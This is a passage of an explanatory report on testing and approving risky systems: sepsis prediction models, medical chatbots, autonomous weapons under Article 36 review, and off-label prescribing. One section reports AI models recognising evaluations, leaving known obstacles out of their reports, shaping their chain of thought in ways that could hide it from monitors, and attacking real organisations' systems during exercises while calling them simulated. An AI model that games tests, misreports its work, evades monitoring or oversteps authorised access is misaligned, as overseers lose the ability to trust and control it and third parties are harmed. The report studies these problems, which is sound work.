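The model's measured accuracy also depended on timing. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model at the same hospital system. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Later in the stay, the records already show signs that doctors suspect sepsis, such as the tests they order, so the model is most accurate at the stage when its warning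 is least useful.

Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), from the health news site STAT, the company changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. This advice implies that evidence from one hospital may not apply to another.

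*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for chatbots. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Given the descriptions directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Some left out important details, and others didn't pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. Tests with simulated patients in place of people did not predict these failures either. The models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the study is still good evidence that a test without users can miss most of what goes wrong in use.

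### Models that recognise a test

A hospital's sepsis model scores a test patient exactly as it would a real one, but a language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and OpenAI has written that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests of models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the card's findings, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) than GPT-6 Astra. Both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Mowshowitz argues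 that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. His argument goes beyond the card's findings, but if a model recognises more of its tests, the same score is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

A model's recognising a test does not in itself invalidate the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card distinguishes *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from *oversight gaming*, in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

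There is some direct evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal features of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement over them.

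The 3/n bound gives a rough idea of how much less a reviewer can conclude when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. If every recognised trial is worthless and the rest resemble real use, about 177 of 300 clean trials would count, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to a still tolerable 1.7%. But if the model also recognised tests without mentioning it, so that only 15 trials went unrecognised, the bound would be about 18%. Extra trials would not help much if the model recognised those as well. Apollo concluded, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model’s alignment or misalignment".

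Reviewers check whether a model has silently recognized a test partly by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. This method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may be able to leave out signs that it has recognized a test.

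OpenAI replies that its worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects security restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests. The instruction matters because being able to hide something is different from choosing to. But evaluation awareness makes the tests behind this reassurance harder to interpret, so they can't settle the matter.

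More realistic tests help to some extent. Anthropic rewrote implausible test scenarios and added a realism filter to Petri, a tool that uses AI models to simulate situations. Both changes reduced evaluation awareness in an experiment with ten models. Tests can also start from real work. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks like these may be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use, but they represent OpenAI's own work better than its customers' work.

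### When the simulation was real

A tester can also be wrong about the test conditions. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found, in a review of 141,006 test runs, three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In September it published a fuller assessment and added a fourth. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards used in released versions.

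The models made different mistakes. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, decided that it was a replica, and stopped when it later realised its error. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points, it usually carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

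In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and would risk harm to finish a task. The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic edited its transcript to make the surroundings look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Without the false description, though, the models would have had less reason to treat real systems as part of an exercise.

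The three incidents reported in July involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the review covered several models and many kinds of run. But they show that a model can fail most of the time under certain conditions even when the average failure rate is very low.

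Anthropic's earlier tests had missed that condition. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Both factors are yes/no, so even the six-trial design would have tested them together if someone had listed both.

Anthropic has since added such exercises to its tests before release. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in the recreated scenario about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. The result may therefore overstate the danger in real use, or the models may be as ready as Mythos 5 was to call real surroundings a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from the result, and says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research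 problem.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a UK AISI test in which the testers had given it access deliberately, not through a setup error. But Anthropic believes that isolating the test systems as planned would have prevented the four incidents in its own tests. A reviewer can check that isolation by trying to reach the internet from inside the test system before the first trial and recording the result.

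## Approving a weapon with conditions on its use

Tests give a weapons reviewer good evidence about some conditions of use and little about others, and the reviewer has to turn that evidence into orders that soldiers can follow. Article 36 sets the legal question but doesn't prescribe a procedure. The ICRC's guide suggests first establishing what the item is, then going through the rules that apply to it, and finally setting limits on its use.

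### From the definition to the general rules

The reviewer must first decide whether Article 36 covers the item. The article applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the treaty doesn't define these terms. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, defines a weapon as an instrument that forces can use to attack an adversary. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a planned way of using either, such as bombing from high altitude or sending drones in swarms. "New" means new to the state acquiring it, so a state must review even a forty-year-old missile it buys from an ally.

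A component belongs to the weapon if the weapon cannot attack without it. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that the review of a missile must include its targeting sensor. Buchan treats the whole of Israel's Iron Dome air defence system as one weapon, because the process runs without interruption from identifying an incoming rocket to firing at it.

The reviewer next looks for a rule about that kind of weapon. Treaties ban blinding lasers, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, among others. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, so reviewers in two countries can reach opposite conclusions about the same mine. Customary law, which comes from the general practice of states, adds bans that don't depend on joining a treaty, such as the ban on poison.

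If no specific rule settles the matter, the reviewer applies the general rules to the weapon's normal or expected use. These rules forbid weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that forces cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit, and weapons expected to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

The ICRC adds a check against the *Martens clause* for cases that no existing rule covers. The clause, which appears in several treaties, says that people remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Buchan thinks states' practice supports using the clause only to interpret other rules. If it is instead a rule in its own right, a reviewer could refuse an autonomous weapon that selects human targets because the public finds this abhorrent, even if the weapon makes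 fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

### Why "some circumstances" makes conditions part of the question

Because Article 36 covers "some or all circumstances", a reviewer has to do more than find a weapon lawful. If using the weapon would break the law in all circumstances, the state must not use it. If using it would break the law only in some, the reviewer has to specify which, and these become the limits on its use. In the symbols used earlier, the reviewer's legal task is to find A.

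Buchan gives the example of an autonomous weapon that starts fires. The law has no general ban on incendiary weapons, but using them against people can break the rule on unnecessary suffering. The reviewer should therefore allow the weapon to attack only structures, or vehicles with nobody in or near them. This condition is stricter than customary law as the ICRC describes it, which permits incendiary weapons against people when a less harmful weapon isn't feasible. The reviewer has good reason to leave that exception out, because a machine that picks its own targets probably can't judge whether it applies, as a soldier can.

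The set of approved uses can also be too small to be useful. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) collects nine states' descriptions of their own weapon review procedures. According to Germany's entry, introducing a weapon ultimately depends on whether forces could use it lawfully in a broad enough range of meaningful operations. A weapon that could be used lawfully only on an empty plain in daylight might fail this test.

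### Judgements that only a commander can make

Three rules of the law of war depend so heavily on the situation that no reviewer can apply them in advance.

*Distinction* requires forces to direct their attacks at military targets. In Buchan's example, a soldier who hears rustling and fires blindly into a wood probably breaks this rule. Firing into the same wood probably doesn't break it if the soldier hears movement while crossing enemy territory, after intelligence reports of a planned attack from there. The rifle is the same in both cases, but what the soldier knows is different.

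*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The value of destroying a bridge rises when an enemy column approaches it, and the number of civilians on it changes by the hour. *Precautions in attack* require a commander to do everything feasible to reduce harm to civilians, even when the expected harm is not excessive, for instance by waiting until a street is empty or choosing a smaller bomb.

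Test results cannot settle these questions, because the share of civilians among a weapon's targets also depends on how many civilians are in the area. Suppose an autonomous weapon recognises 95% of enemy fighters, mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters, and attacks everyone it takes for a fighter. In an area with 20 fighters and 20 civilians, it would attack on average 19 fighters and 0.2 civilians, so about 1% of its targets would be civilians. With 20 fighters and 1,000 civilians, it would attack on average 19 fighters and 10 civilians, raising the civilian share to more than a third. A reviewer can measure the two recognition rates, but only someone with current information about the area can estimate how many civilians are there.

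The reviewer can still judge whether a weapon makes the commander's job harder. For example, if a weapon stays active for hours after launch, the commander must predict who will be in the area later. Buchan argues that reviewers should look for such difficulties and address them by setting conditions on the weapon's use.

### Evidence and the people who judge it

Germany's reviewers normally ask for a full technical description of the weapon, including its actual effects, its reliability and the risks that remain when forces use it as intended. They may also need medical opinions and an account of its environmental effects. Dutch reviewers usually leave reliability to the officials who buy the weapon. An autonomous weapon's reliability in recognising civilians is a legal matter as well as a technical one, so this division suits it less well than it suits a rifle that might jam.

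Belgium provides the compendium's clearest example of a test that led to a condition. Its military academy fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and ran computer models of the impacts. Based on these studies, the review commission recommended user guidelines that included safety distances. This condition is fairly easy to apply because a soldier can estimate a distance.

Evidence about AI is harder to turn into conditions. Buchan points out that a system may distinguish fighters from civilians well in tests even if nobody can explain how, so its success may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy might also alter a school bus's appearance so that the system mistakes it for a military vehicle. If technical experts can't resolve such doubts, he says the reviewer should restrict the weapon to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human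 control throughout. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer should refuse approval.

Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review, so a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser may do it. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field will have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or access to people who have it. Belgium's commission includes a military doctor and an adviser on research and technology, and may consult academics. Even a well-staffed committee may depend on the manufacturer for information. Goussac and Liivoja note that private developers hold much of what a review needs, and can withhold it from the state to protect trade secrets or because they fear liability.

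### How conditions reach the soldiers

Reviewers seldom command the forces that will use the weapon, so someone else usually has to implement their conditions. The compendium's entries, which date from 2017, show how much the arrangements vary.

| State | Force of the review | What happens to limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Binding once the defence minister approves it | They go into operating instructions or orders from the Chief of Defence |
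| New Zealand | Binding | The reviewer may attach them to the approval |
| Germany | Binding unless overruled | They provide a basis for rules on using the weapon |
| Belgium | Advisory, but usually followed | The commission recommends suitable doctrine and training |
| Sweden | Advisory | The reviewers urge the authority concerned to limit use or change the design |
| United States | A legal opinion | The lawyer can recommend measures but generally cannot impose limits alone |

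The Dutch entry is the best evidence that conditional approval is normal practice. Dutch reviewers can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it, and by 2017 they had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. They can also require another review after a set period.

Sweden gives its reviewers more independence but less power. They belong to a body outside the government and the armed forces, and review two or three weapons a year. If a weapon does not comply with the law, they encourage the authority that submitted it to modify the design or limit its use. The authority can follow this advice or appeal to the government.

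Australia's guide to weapons review, which Buchan quotes, lets a reviewer find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Soldiers could read these considerations as either advice or legal limits. For example, a commander told to "consider the weather" may still decide to use the weapon in rain, whereas "do not use in rain" forbids it. Unless the reviewer states which considerations are binding, a unit may treat a legal limit as advice.

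Conditions also have to go in the right document. Rules of engagement suit limits on targets, such as a ban on firing at people with an incendiary weapon. Technical limits, such as a maximum speed, fit better in operating procedures. Training has to cover whatever depends on judgement, including how to recognise when field conditions have become too poor to use the weapon. In the United States, officials other than the reviewer write the rules of engagement and procedures, typically for reasons other than law, so the reviewer's recommendation might not make it into them.

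Participants at a 2023 expert meeting, cited by Buchan, said that users and their legal advisers need to know the circumstances a review covered as well as the limits it imposed. For example, a weapon reviewed for use against one enemy may have no written restriction on use against another only because nobody considered that use.

### A checklist for an armed vehicle

Buchan illustrates the method with an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects targets by pre-programmed criteria. In tests it distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. He suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only where it can comply with the principle of distinction.

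The test results he describes cover only two of the eight possible combinations of speed, ground and weather. They don't show whether the vehicle would work well at low speed on stable ground in the rain, or which of the three factors causes most of the errors. Until someone tests the other combinations, the reviewer should require all three good conditions together.

Buchan does not list the checklist's items, so the version below is one possibility. Its numbers are invented, and a real reviewer would need numbers from test results. The list adds conditions on civilians, the enemy, time and control, because good driving conditions alone would not make the vehicle safe to use.

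| Condition | How the commander could check it | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Speed no higher than 15 km/h | Speed limiter and the vehicle's own log | The limiter is faulty or someone switches it off |
| Firm, level ground along the whole route | Recent aerial images, patrol reports | Shelling or rain has changed the ground since |
| No rain, snow or dust, and visibility of at least 1 km | Observation and weather instruments | Weather changes, or differs at the vehicle's position |
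| No civilians seen in the area in the past hour | Surveillance and local reports | People are indoors, or arrive later |
| Enemy fighters resemble those used in the tests | Recent intelligence | Fighters change their clothing or try to surrender |
| No more than 30 minutes, inside a marked area | Timer and a boundary set in the navigation system | The enemy interferes with satellite signals |
| An operator can stop the vehicle at any time | Trial of the stop command before departure | Jamming or hills block the signal later |

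The commander can set the vehicle's speed, operating time and area, and can check those limits fairly reliably. The ground, the weather, the civilians and the enemy are outside the commander's control, and information about them goes out of date. Strict limits on speed, time and area make these other conditions easier to check. For example, at 15 km/h for 30 minutes, the vehicle can travel at most 7.5 km, so that is the longest route anyone has to inspect.

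The condition on civilians is the weakest of the seven, even though the checklist exists to protect them. It requires only that no civilians have been seen in the past hour, which is easy to check but could be met with a family in a cellar nearby. Requiring that no civilians be in the area would protect them better, but a commander often can't establish that. A reviewer should set a minimum standard for the search, such as the area surveillance has to cover, because otherwise a commander could meet the condition by hardly looking.

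Several items on the departure checklist also have to remain true after the vehicle leaves, since rain, for example, could begin ten minutes later. The approval should therefore name someone to keep watching these conditions and require that person to stop the vehicle when one of them fails. If the signal is lost, the operator can no longer tell the vehicle to stop, so it needs to automatically stop firing.

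The more conditions a checklist has, the less often the vehicle can be used. If the four conditions outside the commander's control each hold 80% of the time, independently, all four hold only about 41% of the time. Rain and soft ground tend to occur together, so the actual figure could be higher. But a vehicle that must stay parked on most days is a poor purchase, and a commander under attack will be tempted to use it anyway. Further tests could justify dropping a condition if they show that it matters little.

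An attack can be unlawful even when the checklist is complete, so the commander still has to decide whether the attack is proportionate and whether a safer alternative is available.

### Targeting software that only advises

Armed forces also use *decision-support systems*, software that recommends targets and leaves the decision to people. States and lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 requires states to review these systems.

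Buchan discusses three Israeli systems, drawing on press reports and an account by Human Rights Watch. Lavender combines data to mark people suspected of belonging to armed groups, Gospel suggests buildings and other structures to attack, and Where's Daddy? tracks targets to their homes. Human analysts check Lavender's and Gospel's suggestions, and officers make the final decisions. Buchan regards all three as means of warfare because they help select targets and so directly affect the ability to attack. Under the same test, software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would need no review.

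Some states' definitions support this reading. Germany's definition covers any object that "directly influences offensive or defensive capabilities" without being a weapon. Norway requires a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning.

The United States, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy but has no general requirement to review means and methods of warfare. Its army's definition, as the compendium gave it in 2017, included only components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", which would exclude software that prints a list of names. A defender of this narrower approach could say that the law already governs the officer who approves each attack, and that a wide definition has no obvious limit. Spreadsheets and satellite photographs also inform targeting, and reviewing every such tool would leave less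 time to review weapons.

The key question is how many of the system's errors the human check catches. Suppose a system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and analysts never reject a correct name. If they catch 80 of the errors, 20 of the remaining 920 names are wrong, or about 2%. If they have little time and catch only 10, then 90 of 990 are wrong, or about 9%. The software is identical in both cases. People reviewing the weapon that strikes these targets would not see the difference, and neither would an officer reviewing one attack, because the error rate shows up only across many decisions. This is a good reason to review the software together with the way analysts use it.

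A review of advisory software could also produce useful conditions. Buchan would have the reviewer of Where's Daddy? warn commanders that striking people at home creates a clear risk of excessive civilian harm. He would require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack, and tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using less destructive munitions. A reviewer of Lavender might require analysts to confirm each name from a source the software had not used.

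Goussac and Liivoja base a duty to review military AI on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. In their view, a state that fields military AI without assessing whether it can be used lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. This duty applies whether or not software counts as a means of warfare, and it also binds states that aren't party to Additional Protocol I. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires reviews before forces field a new weapon, means or method, but he warns that the duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It doesn't cover the study and development of a weapon, and it concerns only the law of war, so a reviewer relying on it alone might never consider the privacy of people under mass surveillance.

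### Essential but insufficient

Goussac and Liivoja argue that states need legal reviews of military AI because the law requires them and because there is no international inspection system for military AI like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Without one, national reviews are the main way for a state to show others that it can use its systems lawfully. A state can keep the results of individual reviews secret and still build some confidence by explaining when it carries out reviews and what standards it applies.

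They also give two reasons why reviews are not enough. First, methods developed for ordinary weapons work less well on AI, which can fail in unfamiliar conditions or after someone has tampered with its training data, though better methods can reduce this problem. Second, even a perfect review applies existing law, so it can't settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of AI states should ban. Nor does it lead states to agree on what the existing rules mean.

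Two states could run the same tests on the same armed vehicle, and one might require an operator to approve every shot while the other required only a working stop button. If both followed their own interpretation of the law in good faith, neither review would have failed, but civilians would have more protection from one army than from the other.

### What outsiders can learn about the results

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, which requires weapons reviews, but a 2019 count that Buchan cites found fewer than 20 countries known to conduct them. Others may conduct reviews without saying so, and states with small armed forces may buy few new weapons, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap.

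Most review results are hard to obtain. The United States classifies its records, and Belgium restricts access to officials who need to know. However, anyone may ask for Sweden's unclassified decisions, and New Zealand's freedom of information law may apply to its reviews. There is good reason for secrecy, since an enemy could use a published list of the conditions in which a vehicle can't recognise civilians to choose when to attack it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the conditions on a weapon's use match its test results.

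Even complete records of refusals would be misleading. Dutch reviewers tell the armed forces early when a refusal is likely, so that the forces can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. Few formal refusals could therefore mean either that reviewers are lenient or that they stop bad proposals before the final stage.

The biggest gap concerns what happens after approval. The compendium's entries for Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK describe how reviewers reach decisions, but none describes a procedure for checking whether units follow the conditions. The survey was about reviews, so armed forces may check this under other arrangements. Without published results, outsiders can't tell how often soldiers ignore a condition or whether the conditions have reduced harm to civilians. Autonomous weapons could make compliance easier to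 study, because a vehicle can record its speed, position and shots, and an inspector could compare that log with the approval after each mission.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group worked from a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The December 2025 version said that states should limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks. It repeated Article 36's question about "some or all circumstances", and called on states to conduct reviews and repeat them after significant modifications. It encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily but included no call to publish results. It also called for investigations of incidents that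 might involve violations of the law, but these would miss a unit that broke a condition of approval without harming anyone.

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

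On 21 November, the treaty's 128 member states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument", as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The decision did not commit states to a binding treaty, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed to opposition from the United States and Russia. The conference president said the work should clarify which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate instead. Every step requires consensus, so a single state can block a common standard for conditions on use. At the September meeting, Russia said that each state should decide for itself how people control these weapons.

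## Leaving each use to a professional's judgement: off-label prescribing

US drug regulators leave much more to the person at the point of use than weapons reviewers do, who try to give commanders limits they can follow. The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label and controls how the company markets it, but doctors may prescribe it *off-label*, for another disease, at another dose or for patients the label doesn't cover. In the symbols used earlier, the label defines A but does not bind the doctors who determine p(c).

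This freedom conflicts with the reason for reviewing drugs. The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) explains that proof that a drug works for one use "provides no guarantee of the effectiveness or safety of additional uses". An ineffective drug can also harm patients indirectly if they take it instead of one that works. But the agency judges a drug for a population, while a doctor's individual patient may differ from the people in the trials or may have already tried every approved drug. A few laws limit doctors directly, including those on controlled substances and state rules on medical practice.

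### What stands in for the regulator

Nobody at the FDA examines an off-label prescription before the patient takes the drug. Five other checks may catch a bad one.

| Check | How it could stop a bad use | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Training and licensing | The doctor sees that the drug doesn't suit the patient | Knowledge of particular drugs goes out of date |
| Liability | A harmed patient can sue | Patients seldom learn that a drug simply didn't work |
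| Professional guidelines | Specialists weigh the evidence and publish advice | A rare disease may have no guideline |
| Insurers' payment rules | The insurer refuses to pay for a poorly supported use | Price may count for more than evidence |
| The patient's consent | The patient can refuse | The patient depends on the doctor's account |

Liability works best against unusual mistakes, because courts in malpractice cases usually compare the doctor with competent colleagues. A common prescribing habit can therefore protect a doctor even when the evidence for it is poor.

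Insurers can steer patients towards off-label treatment as well as keep them from it. Steven Novella, a Yale neurologist writing on the site Science-Based Medicine, gives the example of gabapentin, which is approved for epilepsy and for the nerve pain that follows shingles. Insurers often require doctors to try it first for diabetic nerve pain, an off-label use, because it costs less than the drugs approved for that condition. He thinks the evidence for this use is strong, so the insurers' rule may do no harm. But *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) cites a Swiss study of cancer drugs, which found that insurers were no more likely to pay for an off-label treatment when clinical trials supported it.

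US courts have generally not required doctors to tell patients that a use is off-label. China's Physician Law of 2021 does require the patient's explicit consent, along with evidence for the use and checks by the hospital. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* collected 28 articles on off-label prescribing. 26 dealt with how often it happens, but only four looked at whether doctors obtained consent and four at whether hospitals carried out reviews. Although the law requires these checks, there is so far little evidence about whether they work.

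### How much prescribing falls outside the label

The best-known US estimate comes from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford's *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006). It used a national survey of about 3,500 doctors, who reported on their patients during two consecutive workdays each quarter. For 160 common drugs, the researchers checked whether the label covered each diagnosis the doctors gave. If it didn't, they looked up the use in a drug reference work and counted it as supported only if the entry listed at least good evidence.

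They estimated that 21% of prescribing in 2001 was off-label, or 150 million uses (95% confidence interval 127 to 173 million). About 73% of those uses (61% to 84%) had little or no scientific support, which amounts to about 15% of all prescribing of these drugs. Gabapentin had the highest off-label share, at 83%. Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006) adds that doctors commonly prescribed it for bipolar disorder and chronic pain, although the evidence for these uses was inadequate.

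Novella warns that the 73% figure depends on many hidden assumptions. Some of it may come from doctors giving children drugs tested only in adults, which is different from using a drug for a disease it has never helped. But Radley and colleagues sorted uses by diagnosis, so this probably explains little of their figure. Novella's stronger point is that doctors sometimes reason from one drug to a similar one, or from one kind of nerve pain to another, and a reference work that rates each pair of drug and diagnosis separately does not count this as support.

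Researchers in Quebec had better information about why doctors prescribed each drug, because the electronic records there required a reason for every new prescription. According to MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events* (2015), Tewodros Eguale and colleagues found that 17,847 of 151,305 new prescriptions, or 11.8%, were off-label, and that 80.9% of these lacked strong evidence. A 2012 paper from the group had put the off-label share at 11%. The group's data came from primary care, so they are weak evidence of how specialists prescribe.

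Blankart and Lichtenberg give a more recent estimate from a US household survey. They matched about 1.6 million prescriptions for 46,770 patients from 2016 to 2021 against a database of approved uses. They found that 25% were off-label when they counted a prescription as on-label if any of the patient's conditions matched an approved use. The share was 44% when they considered only the condition linked to that prescription.

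If a patient with epilepsy and a bad back takes gabapentin for the back, the broad definition counts the use as on-label because of the epilepsy, so it misses some off-label use. The narrow definition correctly counts this use as off-label, but it misclassifies a use whenever the survey links the drug to the wrong condition. The true off-label share for these drugs may well lie between the two estimates.

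| Study | Patients and years | Off-label share | Share of off-label use with weak or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radley and colleagues | US office patients, 2001 | 21% | 73% |
| Eguale and colleagues, reported by MDedge | Quebec primary care, 2005–2009 | 11.8% | 80.9% |
| Blankart and Lichtenberg | US households, 2016–2021 | 25% or 44% | Not measured |

The three studies differ too much in method to show a trend. All of them compare drugs with diagnoses, so they leave out prescriptions for an approved disease at an unapproved dose.

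Doctors prescribe drugs off-label before they have long experience with them. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a finding that off-label use made up as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval.

### Whether doctors know what the label covers

A doctor who believes that the FDA has approved a use may not look for the evidence behind it. In *U.S. physician knowledge of the FDA-approved indications and evidence base*, Chen, Wynia and colleagues (2009) asked physicians whether the FDA had approved the drug for the condition in each of 14 drug-condition pairs. They mailed the survey to 1,199 physicians, about half in primary care and half psychiatrists, and the adjusted response rate was 47%.

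The average respondent got 55% right, not far above chance for yes-or-no questions. For drugs that respondents had prescribed in the past year, the average rose only to 60%. Forty-one percent of respondents believed that the FDA had approved at least one poorly supported use.

Most of the mistakes were understandable, however, because respondents were much more likely to believe that the FDA had approved a use if the evidence for it was good (a correlation of 0.74). One of the uses they were asked about was gabapentin for diabetic nerve pain, and Novella calls believing it was approved one of the easiest mistakes to make. A doctor who knows the evidence but misremembers the label may still treat patients well.

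Some doctors gave quetiapine, an antipsychotic, to agitated patients with dementia. UChicago Medicine's *Off-label use* (2009) reports that 13% of respondents, and 19% of those who had prescribed it for that purpose, thought the FDA had approved this use. This confusion is harder to excuse, because an FDA advisory at the time specifically urged caution about the use.

### Measuring the harm

Antipsychotics increase the risk of death in people with dementia. In the 17 placebo-controlled trials behind the FDA's warning, about 4.5% of patients on the drugs died over a typical ten weeks, compared with about 2.6% of those on placebo. A doctor treating 20 such patients would expect 0.9 deaths instead of 0.5. The doctor could easily see patients become calmer, but could not notice that difference in deaths among frail old people, many of whom would die of something else.

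Eguale and colleagues looked for harm across many drugs. They followed the 46,021 Quebec adults who had received the prescriptions and counted the times a doctor stopped a drug because of an adverse event. The rate was 12.5 per 10,000 person-months for on-label use and 19.7 for off-label use. At these rates, if 1,000 patients took a drug for a year, about 15 would stop because of an adverse event with on-label use and about 24 with off-label use. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and drugs, the rate was 44% higher for off-label use.

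The excess came mainly from off-label uses without strong evidence, where the adjusted rate was 54% higher than for on-label uses. Off-label uses with strong evidence carried about the same risk as on-label ones, as McGill University's *BEWARE* also reports. This result is less certain because it rests on only about 3,400 prescriptions. The estimated rate was 10% above the on-label rate, with a confidence interval from 12% below to 38% above.

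If these differences are causal, a ban on all off-label prescribing would stop the fifth of off-label uses that have good evidence, for little gain in safety. A rule aimed at the other four-fifths would prevent more harm per patient affected. But the study was observational, and doctors may have used drugs off-label in patients who were already more likely to react badly. It also counted only side effects that led a doctor to stop the drug, so a patient who took a useless drug for a year without side effects would appear in these figures as a success.

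Blankart and Lichtenberg found that patients with more off-label prescriptions had worse health and higher medical spending, even after adjusting for 477 medical conditions. They call this a correlation and warn that disease severity may explain it, since the sickest patients are the ones who run out of approved drugs.

They also found that on-label prescribing often conflicts with other parts of the label. By their measure, patients had a *contraindication*, a condition in which the drug's risks outweigh any possible benefit, in 56% of on-label prescriptions and 49% of off-label ones. They matched broad disease categories against a database, which probably exaggerates the danger, but one can't assume from these figures that doctors who stay within the approved uses also follow the warnings.

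### Patients whom the label leaves out

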